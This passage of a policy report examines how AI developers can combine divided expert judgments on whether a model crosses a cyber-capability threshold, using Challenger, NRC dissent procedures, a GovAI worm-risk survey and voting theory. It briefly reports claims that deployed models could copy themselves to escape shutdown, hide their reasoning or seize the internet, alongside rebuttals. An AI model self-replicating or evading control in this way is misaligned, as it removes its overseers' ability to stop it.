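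NASA could not rule out a failure of the seals, but in practice the engineers who objected had to prove the launch unsafe. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that this was the reverse of the normal procedure, in which they had to prove that a launch was safe.

Asking the engineers for better evidence was reasonable, but they had only a few hours to prepare it. They presented examples of damaged seals, including one from a warm day, which made temperature look less important. The commission later added the flights without damage, which showed that heat had damaged the seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The data that could have supported the alarm already existed, so a developer that asks for reproducible evidence should also give the expert time and help to produce it.

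The commission also found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' continuing opposition. A rule for acting on alarms would not have helped unless it had also required someone to report the objection to those officials.

Challenger is a famous case because the engineers were right, so it does not show how often engineers have opposed launches that would have gone well.

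### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, has formal procedures for employees who disagree. The agency encourages staff to voice their best professional judgement even when it conflicts with the prevailing view or a management decision, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*.

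The procedure depends on when the disagreement arises. The NRC explained in a review of its own programme that someone who helps write or review a draft document can file a non-concurrence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* reports that a non-concurrence requires a formal written response. An employee who is dissatisfied with that response, or who disagrees with a decision they had no part in, can file a differing professional opinion, which a three-person panel may then investigate.

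The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two cases in which panels supported the dissenter. In one, an employee argued that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station. In the other, the NRC cited the Cooper plant in Nebraska for five violations after a June 2017 inspection, and an employee objected that they did not break any federal rules. The panel agreed that the agency had lacked justification. The same procedure thus showed that the NRC had possibly missed a problem at Columbia and had raised a false alarm at Cooper.

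These cases show that a dissenter can win, but two examples do not give a success rate, and the advocacy group that described them often criticises the NRC. People who know the agency also think the process needs work. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop of former commissioners, senior leaders and staff whose agenda included improvements to the differing-opinion process.

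A developer could copy the principle that one employee can force an investigation without dictating its result. At Cooper, the employee objected after the NRC had issued its inspection report. A developer would need to investigate earlier, before releasing the model, because it cannot fully take back a release the way a regulator can withdraw a citation.

### False alarms, strategy and delay

Giving every expert the power to stop a release creates a version of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the members want what is best for the group, the action happens too often, because it takes only one person who overestimates its value. If the action is stopping a release, the person who most overestimates the danger decides. If nine experts each raise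 a false alarm 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will raise a false alarm 61% of the time.

The curse also applies to developers. If several have similar models and each decides alone, the one that most underestimates the danger will release first. A developer that cites the curse as a reason to ignore the one expert who raises an alarm should therefore also worry if it is the only company that thinks release is safe.

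*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposed a principle that would discourage people from acting alone, to reduce the unilateralist's curse. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defended unilateral action and pointed out that the 2016 paper conceded that history does not clearly support the principle. Too much conformity could suppress dissent like the Challenger engineers' objection.

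Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. Suppose one in ten models that reach a panel has crossed the threshold. If the developer acts on every alarm, about 15% of its holds will be justified, compared with 67% if it requires three alarms before acting. Staff who have been through six or seven unnecessary holds may treat the next as a formality.

Some experts may raise an alarm for strategic reasons, for example because they oppose the technology or work with a competitor. Others may stay silent because they want the developer to hire them again. The effect of one such person depends on the rule:

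| Alarms needed | False alarms if one expert always raises the alarm | Misses if one expert never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 19% | 5% |
| 5 (a majority) | 0.5% | 41% |

If one alarm is enough to trigger action, a member who always raises it makes the rule useless, while a member who never does has little effect. A majority rule is less vulnerable to a constant objector but more vulnerable to members who stay silent. When the developer chooses and pays the panel, pressure to stay silent may be the greater danger, which favours requiring fewer alarms.

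The harm that delay does to defenders is harder to quantify. Some specialists, including Joshua Saxe, argue against restricting such models. In February, OpenAI expected that powerful hacking abilities would spread quickly and that helping defenders would become centrally important. Withholding a new model mainly deprives defenders if attackers already have a comparable one, but otherwise it also keeps the new capability from attackers.

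### Responding in stages

A developer can act on an alarm without stopping everything. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August allowed for more testing, in which OpenAI planned to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations.

Suppose that, in the nine-expert example, one or two alarms lead to a two-week hold and a retest by a separate team, while three or more lead directly to full restrictions. Suppose also that the retest detects 90% of models over the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those under it. The developer would then fully restrict 11% of models under the threshold and miss 0.3% of those over it. Requiring two alarms without a retest would miss about as many, 0.4%, but would restrict about twice as many models under the threshold, 23%. The staged response would, however, put 56% of models under the threshold through the two-week hold.

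These figures hold only if the retest does not repeat the panel's mistakes. A team that used the same tools and time limits could easily overlook the same danger. The retest should also examine the specific capability that raised the alarm. If an expert thinks the model could break into power-station controllers, another two weeks of browser tests won't show whether the expert is right.

The developer also has to decide in advance what happens if the retest is inconclusive. If the release goes ahead automatically, a team that wants it has a reason to test slowly. If the hold continues automatically, a vague alarm could block the model for months. One compromise is to allow a single extension, after which the hold continues only if someone has reproduced the evidence or the developer has failed to run the test the expert named. During that time, vetted defenders could use the model under the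 security controls for the higher level, which would reduce the harm from the delay.

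## What the experts disagree about, and which experts are asked

Retesting a model can settle whether an alarm about its capabilities is justified, but experts may disagree about things that no test of the model would resolve. They may interpret the threshold differently, draw different conclusions about real attacks from the same test results, hold different beliefs about attackers and defenders, or favour different policies. A developer should find out which of these differences divide its panel before choosing how to combine the answers.

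### Four sources of disagreement

Even the developers define their cyber thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording and finds that OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model adds. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High definition but not DeepMind's. Tyler Johnston's question about exploits "of all severity levels" was also about wording, so more test results would not have answered it.

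Experts who agree on the wording may still disagree about what a test result implies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues reported that no model from before 2026 had finished it, but that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. One expert might take six out of ten as a rough guide to the model's success rate in real attacks. Another might discount it heavily because the exercise gives every model a way into the network, whereas a criminal has to find one.

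Other disagreements are about people rather than models, such as how many criminal groups would attempt an attack or how quickly companies install security updates. For example, the two groups in SaferAI's pilot disagreed about how well criminals could use a model's help.

Finally, experts can agree on all the facts and still want different policies. One may favour releasing a model they believe is over the threshold because defenders need it, while another may want to delay it even though they think it is probably under.

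The five answers to disagreement suit different sources:

| What divides the experts | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The meaning of the threshold | A panel discussion to bring out the different readings, after which the developer chooses one and asks again |
| What tests imply about real attacks | Performance weighting, if experts can predict the results of realistic tests; a minority alarm, if the expert has a working exploit |
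| Facts about attackers and defenders | An average if the estimates are scattered; a report of the split if there are distinct schools of thought |
| Which policy is best | A report of the split, for whoever is accountable for the decision |

### Why averaging cannot repair a difference of definition

Experts' errors can cancel out only around a single correct answer. If the experts define the threshold differently, each definition has its own.

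Suppose a developer lists 20 hardened systems and asks whether a model can break into "many" of them. Two experts expect it to break into about eight. One takes "many" to mean at least five and answers 95%. The other takes it to mean at least 15 and answers 1%. The average, 48%, is far too low on one reading and far too high on the other. Asking 50 more experts would only show more precisely how common each reading is.

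The developer also cannot use performance weighting to choose between the readings of "many". If it instead defines "many" as at least ten and asks again, both experts might answer 20%.

Averaging across definitions makes sense in one case, when a developer wants to know how a court or regulator would apply an ambiguous rule. The developer should then weight each answer by the probability that the court or regulator would adopt the definition behind it, which may have little to do with how many panellists use that definition.

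### GovAI's study of AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the AI policy research nonprofit GovAI, avoided much of this difficulty in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) by specifying the capability in the question. They studied worms (malicious programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves) that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They estimated that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively.

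Both worms relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked. Halstead and Righetti concluded that obtaining such "elite exploits" is the main obstacle to building a similar worm. They defined these as exploits that need no action by the victim, let the attacker run code remotely, give at least an administrator's control, and work on software used by more than 10 million systems.

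They then asked respondents to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume the model had no safeguards and anyone could download it. Because the question specified what the model could do, respondents could disagree mainly about attackers, defenders and policy.

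GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts replied, although two experts completed only a shorter version. In the second wave, held in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts replied again. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' own estimates, and they had no chance to discuss their answers.

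These are the median estimates for 2026 from the first wave:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, given the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
| Increase in that chance compared with no further AI progress | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage, given the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

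Halstead and Righetti described this as broad agreement on the size of the risk, and the groups' medians are within a factor of three of each other. That may be close enough to show that developers should test for the capability. But it would not settle the decision for a developer that holds back any model with more than a 25% chance of enabling such an attack, because the median expert's estimate is above 25% and the median superforecaster's is below it.

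The damage figures are also weaker than the rest. Halstead and Righetti found the $10 billion and $15 billion baselines implausible because they are about ten times what the historical record suggests. They gave more weight to a separate model, which multiplied attackers' capability by their willingness and the likely damage. Under that model, the AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major attack. Within each group of estimators, the upper end of the 90% interval for that attack's expected damage was between 10 and 100 times the lower end.

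### Where GovAI's respondents disagreed

The overall estimates conceal sharper disagreements about who would attack. In the second wave, respondents estimated the chance that at least one attacker of each type would be willing to launch a data-damaging worm within a year if able to. They also estimated the chance that a randomly chosen attacker of that type could build elite exploits with a year's effort. The medians assume no further AI progress:

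| Attacker | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters | Able: experts | Able: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professional | 85% | 99% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 60% | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| State team of 100 | 57% | 18% | 27% | 70% |
| State team of 1,000 | 35% | 5% | 94% | 95% |

Some experts gave the state teams of 100 a 1% to 5% chance of being able to build elite exploits, while others gave them more than 50%. That wave had only four experts, so the median of 27% was probably the midpoint between the low and high estimates rather than a figure any expert had given.

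The two groups also saw the danger coming from different places. One can get a rough idea of this by multiplying each attacker's median willingness and ability, together with the medians for the other work of building a worm. The experts' figures then give a 32% chance of an attack by one of the strongest states and 8% by a weaker state such as North Korea, with almost nothing from criminal teams. The superforecasters' figures give 5%, 12% and 11%. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances for each type of attacker, the chance of at least one attack is:

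1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

This comes to about 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. These totals are only an illustration, because both are well above the historical rate of about 13% a year for major worms, and multiplying medians ignores the spread of opinion. But a developer that averaged them would miss that a safeguard that stopped criminals but not states would remove a large part of the risk the superforecasters estimate and hardly any of the risk the experts estimate.

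Halstead and Righetti put the willingness of ten-person teams at 4%, compared with medians of 60% and 90% among their respondents. They argued that criminal gangs avoid attacks that would attract the police. The gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008, for example, never used it for a major attack after it spread too widely. Their figures for the ability of ten-person teams and state teams of 100 were closer to the survey's, but they had adjusted those figures towards the respondents' views, so the agreement is not independent support for the survey's results.

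Part of the disagreement about willingness may come from how the question was asked. The chance that at least one team is willing depends on how many teams there are. Respondents thought there were between 100 and 1,000 of this kind. If two people agree that each team has a 0.2% chance of being willing, the one who assumes 100 teams should answer 18% and the one who assumes 1,000 should answer 86%. Halstead and Righetti later thought it might have been better to ask about the number of attackers separately.

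Respondents also disagreed widely about how much two release policies would reduce the risk, compared with letting anyone download an unprotected model. One policy was to keep the model on the company's servers and train it to refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give vetted defenders access four months before full release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk. Some respondents worried that sophisticated attackers would steal the model and sell exploits as a service. Others doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many flaws, or thought that the eventual release would cancel out the benefit.

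The survey's forecasts of when AI would reach the capability now look too late. The survey report's summary gives median dates of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, although a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative because of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026 and first gave only to vetted defenders. Mythos produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts by an earlier Claude model.

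Halstead and Righetti knew of no single Mythos exploit that met all four parts of their definition. The closest one affected FreeBSD, an operating system with too few users to qualify. But they found it hard to rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would let enough moderately skilled hackers build elite exploits. Astra's browser exploit helped persuade OpenAI that Astra was Critical, but it would probably fail the same definition because the victim has to open a web page.

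### The dispute between safety researchers and security practitioners

GovAI's respondents gave numbers on the same questions, which makes their disagreements easier to sort out than the public argument between AI safety researchers and cybersecurity practitioners. In a TIME article, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, Booth (2026) described the two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

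Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, explained how safety researchers and security practitioners understood the Hugging Face breach. Safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment, and they expect such failures to become more common and more damaging as models grow more capable and learn to reason covertly. Security practitioners largely saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. They did not think the breach showed that AI had reached a new milestone in hacking.

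Some people at AI companies have given much stronger warnings. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the entire internet.

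Johnson (2026) collected security specialists' replies in the CyberScoop article *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered Coxon that the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, found almost only in data centres. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said Amodei's scenario was "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the network would survive or escape the police. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but objected to people using cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about doom.

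In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argued against restrictions. Saxe said that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software with AI before releasing it, while attackers already have downloadable models that nobody monitors and that are only a few months behind the best. On this view, withholding a new model mostly hurts defenders. Saxe wanted developers to offer advanced cyber functions widely, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and wanted American companies to release stronger downloadable models so that the world does not come to depend on Chinese ones.

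Much of this argument is about something other than whether a model meets a cyber threshold. Tait's point about supercomputers is a reason to doubt that a model could escape and run itself elsewhere, but OpenAI's Critical definition does not require that. A paying customer could use the model to attack a bank without the model leaving its data centre. Saxe could likewise accept that Astra is Critical and still think OpenAI should offer Astra's cyber functions to many more people. A developer that asked both experts only whether to "treat the model as dangerous" would learn little about the model.

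The experts do disagree about some facts, and events can test these. In July, Saxe wrote that supporters of restrictions had implied a crisis should already have arrived, and that attackers had not caused one. In late October, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported an unusually high number of serious vulnerabilities and attacks, many involving AI, and growing fears of a "hackpocalypse" that could take out large parts of the internet. A bad month weakens Saxe's argument from the absence of a crisis, but not the argument that defenders need the same tools, which it might even strengthen.

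The two communities also overlap. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported that more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that hospitals and companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks. Security experts have also called for tighter oversight, according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Kapoor and Narayanan took a middle position. They thought that known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that the problem of controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. They also admitted that they had been too confident companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

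### How the choice of experts can set the result

A developer can predict much about a panel's verdict from who is invited. Suppose it recruits ten people who answer like GovAI's respondents, so that each cyber expert gives a 41% chance of a $10 billion worm and each superforecaster gives 15%. The mean is about 36% with eight cyber experts and two superforecasters, but about 20% if those numbers are swapped. If the developer holds back models above 30%, it would hold back the model under the first panel but not the second.

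It isn't obvious which group to ask, because the experts know more about exploits but superforecasters have shown they can predict events, mostly in geopolitics. GovAI's question was also hard for both groups because it was hypothetical and nobody would ever score the answers.

GovAI recruited its experts through a convenience sample, asking people who were available and easy to reach. Halstead and Righetti warned that these experts might not represent the field. Some had also commented on drafts of the report, so they may have been more familiar with or sympathetic to its argument than other specialists. When experts left and their number fell from eight to four, the superforecasters' share of the sample rose from 62% to 76%, which would have moved any average of all respondents towards the superforecasters' views.

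Financial ties create a different problem. An employee who owns shares in a developer may gain from a release, and an outside tester may want the developer's next contract. A security company can sell more protection if customers fear AI attacks, but it may also want unrestricted access to the best models for its own products. A safety organisation may depend on donors who worry about catastrophe. These ties do not show that anyone's judgement is wrong, and for the security company it isn't clear which way the bias would go. GovAI paid its respondents an average of about $700 each for their time, but the payment did not depend on their answers.

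Excluding everyone with ties to the developer would usually exclude the people who know its strongest models best, because they work there. The developer could instead let them present evidence and answer questions, but leave the estimates to others. It could also calculate the result with and without the members who have ties. If the verdict changes, the people making the go or no-go decision should know.

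Choosing members by what they know would also help. A panel on the Critical definition might need someone who breaks into browsers, someone who runs industrial equipment, someone who tracks criminal groups and someone who responds to attacks at an ordinary company. The developer could ask safety organisations and security bodies to nominate candidates for each place. It would be better for a regulator to choose the members, because a developer could choose mild critics.

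### What evidence would narrow each disagreement

Disputes about wording call for a sharper definition. Anterola and colleagues proposed a series of common minimum thresholds. The lowest would apply if a model could complete the whole 32-step network attack even once, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and a preset number of attempts. The budget matters because models kept improving with more tokens, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million.

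Anterola and colleagues want to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the matter, but their rule would not do so. It applies the threshold only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, and with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 45%. Requiring two successes, or a lower end above 2%, would do what they intended. Higher thresholds, for finding flaws and for breaking into hardened targets without help, would also need precise definitions. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so there is nothing yet to harmonise at that level.

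To find out what test results imply about real attacks, developers could run the same attack on two copies of a network, one with a security team watching and responding. This comparison could also supply seed questions for performance weighting.

GovAI imagined an uplift study, which would measure how much a model helps people. Such a study could be run. Researchers would give some moderately skilled hackers the model and others only ordinary tools, then count how many in each group built an elite exploit in three months. The study would need many participants. If five of 20 hackers with the model succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 9% to 49%, and even 25 successes out of 100 would give an interval of 17% to 35%. Participants would also produce dangerous exploits.

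Facts about attackers depend on incident data, which is poor. Anterola and colleagues used an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Major worms are also too rare for counting them to be much use. At the historical rate of 13% a year, one would be expected about every eight years.

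Exploit prices might give an earlier signal. Brokers pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and Halstead and Righetti argued that if individual hackers could build them, supply would grow and prices would quickly collapse. A sharp fall in prices would support the view that AI had removed the obstacle, although better security has been pushing prices up. For defenders, the most useful figure may be how fast people install updates. Halstead and Righetti expected new AI capabilities to favour attackers for the first weeks or months, partly because AI can write a fix much faster than millions of users can install it, but they lacked good recent data on how long installation takes.

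Evidence can also narrow disagreements about policy, particularly about whether safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues calculated that keeping the added harm from a model like Mythos below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. That figure rests on the researchers' own assumptions, and rises to about 7.5% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion. But auditors can use the calculation to decide what to measure, such as how often a developer approves a criminal as a trusted user, and how often attackers get past its monitoring or steal an approved account.

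No audit can determine how much harm is acceptable. California's law treats $1 billion in damage from one incident as catastrophic, while OpenAI's framework focuses on damage in the hundreds of billions. A worm as damaging as NotPetya would exceed California's threshold tenfold but fall far below OpenAI's. Experts who agreed exactly on the chance of such an attack could still disagree about whether to release the model.

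## How the choice of rule changes the go or no-go decision

A developer may define its threshold precisely, share all its evidence, and still face a divided panel. Suppose seven experts put the chance that a model is over the threshold at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 60% and 90%. The developer must either release the model with ordinary protections or add the stronger safeguards it reserves for models over the threshold.

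The mean of the seven estimates is 30%. The log-odds pool, which averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, is 24.6%, and the median is 15%. If the developer calls a vote, the panel decides by five to two that the model is not over the threshold, because only two experts think it probably is.

Performance weights could move the result either way. If the most alarmed expert had done best on the seed questions and received 40% of the weight, with 10% for each of the others, the result would be:

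0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × (5 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 60) = 48%

If the least alarmed expert had done best instead, the same calculation would give 22.5%. A Delphi organiser who wanted estimates within 20 points of each other would have no result yet, because the highest and lowest are 85 points apart.

### Deriving the cutoff from the costs of the two errors

A probability leads to a decision only if the developer has a cutoff. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Adding safeguards is a mistake only if the model is under the threshold, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. An ordinary release is a mistake only if the model is over, so its expected cost is p × M. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when:

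p × M > (1 − p) × F

This rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The cutoff is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

Doctors use the same formula. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) applies it to a patient who may have a disease. Failing to treat a sick patient is a miss, and treating a healthy one is a false alarm.

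The cost of a miss or a false alarm is the loss compared with the correct decision, so a miss includes only the harm that safeguards would have prevented. Suppose a model over the threshold would cause $10 billion in damage, and safeguards would prevent 80% of it but cost $1 billion in delay and lost use. A miss then costs $8 billion − $1 billion = $7 billion, a false alarm costs $1 billion, and the cutoff is 12.5%. If the safeguards would prevent only 30% of the damage, a miss costs $2 billion and the cutoff rises to 33%. Weaker safeguards are therefore worth adding only when the model is more likely to be over the threshold, and a developer with no better option should consider holding the model back.

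### The verdicts at four cost ratios

This table applies each rule to the seven estimates. "Add" means that the developer adds the safeguards, and "proceed" means an ordinary release.

| Rule | Result | Miss costs the same (cutoff 50%) | Miss costs 3 times as much (25%) | 4 times (20%) | 9 times (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | Proceed | Add | Add | Add |
| Log-odds pool | 24.6% | Proceed | Proceed | Add | Add |
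| Median | 15% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Add |
| 40% of weight on the most alarmed expert | 48% | Proceed | Add | Add | Add |
| 40% of weight on the least alarmed expert | 22.5% | Proceed | Proceed | Add | Add |
| Majority vote on whether the model is over | 2 of 7 | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| Act on any two alarms | 2 alarms | Add | Add | Add | Add |

With a cost ratio of 3, the mean leads to safeguards, whereas the log-odds pool and the median lead to an ordinary release. The expert opinions about the model and the judgment of how bad a miss would be are the same in all three cases, so the decision differs only because of the formula.

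The majority vote gives the same verdict in every column because the experts voted on whether the model was probably over the threshold, which in effect uses a cutoff of 50%. The developer could instead tell the experts the cost ratio and ask whether it should add safeguards. At a ratio of 9, the experts at 15%, 20%, 60% and 90% would all vote yes, and safeguards would win by at least four votes to three. If the number of experts is odd and each applies the cutoff to their own estimate, this vote always gives the same verdict as the median. The verdict from acting on two alarms also does not depend on the cost ratio, unless the developer considers the ratio when choosing how many alarms to require.

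Small changes in the estimates would reverse some of these verdicts. At a ratio of 3, the log-odds pool would cross the cutoff if the expert at 20% had said 23%. The mean would stay above the cutoff unless the estimates fell by a total of at least 35 points, for example if the most alarmed expert said 55% or less. The median would cross only if two of the five sceptical experts moved above 25%.

When a result is close to the cutoff, the two choices also have similar expected losses. If the log-odds pool is right, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 0.74 for an ordinary release and 0.75 for adding safeguards. If the median is right, the losses are 0.45 and 0.85. A developer should therefore report the distance from the cutoff along with the verdict.

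### When each condition passes but the conclusion fails

So far each expert has given one answer about the whole threshold. A developer might instead ask about its parts, since the first route to OpenAI's Critical level, building zero-day exploits, combines three conditions. Suppose three experts each reject a different one:

| Expert | Exploits of all severity levels? | Many hardened systems? | No human intervention? | Threshold met? |
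|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit developer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control-systems engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Penetration tester | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition has majority support, yet all three experts agree that the model has not met the threshold by this route. The four majority answers are jointly inconsistent, even though each expert's own answers are consistent.

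*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed a version of it in courts with several judges, where a majority can find that a contract was valid and a majority that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only a minority holds the defendant liable. In the paper's other example, which has the same pattern as the table, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks that one of three things is false: that the danger is serious, that the device would work, or that they can afford the loss.

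A group can resolve the contradiction by voting only on the conclusion, or by voting on the conditions and deriving the conclusion from them. In the table, voting on the conclusion would put the model under the threshold, and voting on the conditions would put it over.

The votes on the conditions can contain more information than the experts' overall verdict, even when that verdict is unanimous and hard to overrule. Suppose each expert judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and each condition has an even chance of being true before the votes. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a condition is true by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and a rejection divides them by 4. Two acceptances and one rejection leave each condition with odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the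 model is slightly more likely than not to have crossed the threshold, even though every expert thinks it has not.

Under the same assumptions about accuracy, a majority vote on the conclusion would miss 48% of the models that meet all three conditions, because an expert who misjudges even one condition votes against the conclusion. Voting on each condition would miss 28%, but it would raise the false alarm rate from 4.5% to 8.3% for models that fail exactly one condition.

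The advantage disappears if the lone expert who rejects a condition is the one who knows the most about it. The control-systems engineer may be the only one who understands power stations, and the other two may have accepted "many hardened systems" because of what they saw in browsers. A majority vote on that condition would then overrule the expert best placed to judge it.

Voting by condition isn't always the more cautious method either. OpenAI's definition has a second route to Critical: devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets. Suppose one expert thinks the model qualifies only by the first route, another thinks it qualifies only by the second, and a third thinks it qualifies by neither. Two of the three experts think the model is Critical, so a vote on the conclusion puts it over the threshold. A vote on each route puts it under, because only one expert accepts each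 route.

### Why no voting rule avoids the dilemma

List and Pettit proved that replacing the majority rule with another voting rule would not solve the problem. No procedure that accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all members alike and treats all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group answers. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements, and List and Pettit described four workable ways to do so.

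One option is to treat some propositions as more basic than others, as a group does when it votes on the conditions. But people can disagree about which ones are basic. An expert might be surer that a model is not Critical than about any single condition, and might reason backwards from that to the conditions.

Another option is to give one person the authority to resolve the conflict. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already has a Chair who can do this. List and Pettit suggested allowing appeals against such a person's decision, which would give outvoted experts some protection.

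A group can also try to bring its members' views closer together, though they needn't agree completely. Majority voting stays consistent if an odd number of experts can line up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. A panel that ranges from most sceptical to most alarmed may meet this condition. The three experts in the table don't, because each is sceptical about something different.

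Finally, a group can accept only the propositions that have overwhelming support and leave the others undecided. Under List and Pettit's result, when there are three conditions and a conclusion, each accepted proposition needs the support of more than three quarters of the members, which means six experts on a panel of seven or all three on a panel of three. The panel in the table would then agree that the model had not met the threshold but take no position on why. These judgments are consistent but help little in deciding what to test next.

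### Averaging before or after multiplying

Probabilities create a similar problem. Suppose a threshold has two conditions. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both consider the conditions independent, so each puts the chance that the model meets both at 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the average of their answers is also 0.09.

If the developer averages the estimates for each condition before multiplying, it gets 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25. With a cutoff of 20%, the developer would add safeguards under this second calculation but not under the first. Using the median or the log-odds pool instead of the mean would not change either result.

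The gap depends on how the experts' estimates vary together. For two conditions with estimates x and y:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive if experts who give one condition a high probability tend to give the other a high probability too, and negative if they tend to give the other a low one. Here it is −0.16, which gives 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. In the earlier example of a three-step attack, one expert gave higher estimates at every step, so averaging first made the result too low instead of too high.

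*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains that a linear pool usually doesn't preserve independence, even when every expert thinks two events are independent. If the developer pools the two experts' full opinions, each condition has a 50% chance of being true, and there is a 9% chance that both are. But if the first condition turns out to be true, the chance of the second falls to 0.09 / 0.5, or 18%. This makes sense if one expert is the better judge. The first condition being true would be evidence that the better judge is the expert who gave it 90%, and that expert doubts the second.

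It makes less sense if each expert knows about a different condition. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, set out an alternative in which the group first pools the probabilities of the basic events and then derives the rest. They warned that a consensus about a combined event may be "spurious", because people can agree on it without agreeing on any of the reasons. The two experts' shared figure of 9% is an example, because each is nearly sure that the model would fail a condition that the other thinks it would probably meet.

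Dietrich and List allowed the basic events to be dependent. The group could also estimate how strongly the events are related and use that estimate when combining their probabilities. A model that can find flaws in many hardened systems is probably also better at working without help, so a developer that just multiplied the pooled probabilities could underestimate the chance that the model meets both conditions.

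If one expert understands the whole problem better than the others, but the developer doesn't know which one, the developer should average the experts' final answers. If different experts know about different conditions, it should pool their estimates for each condition before combining across conditions, preferably giving more weight to the experts who know about that condition. The developer can usually tell which case applies from the experts' backgrounds, before seeing any estimates.

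### What another round of testing is worth

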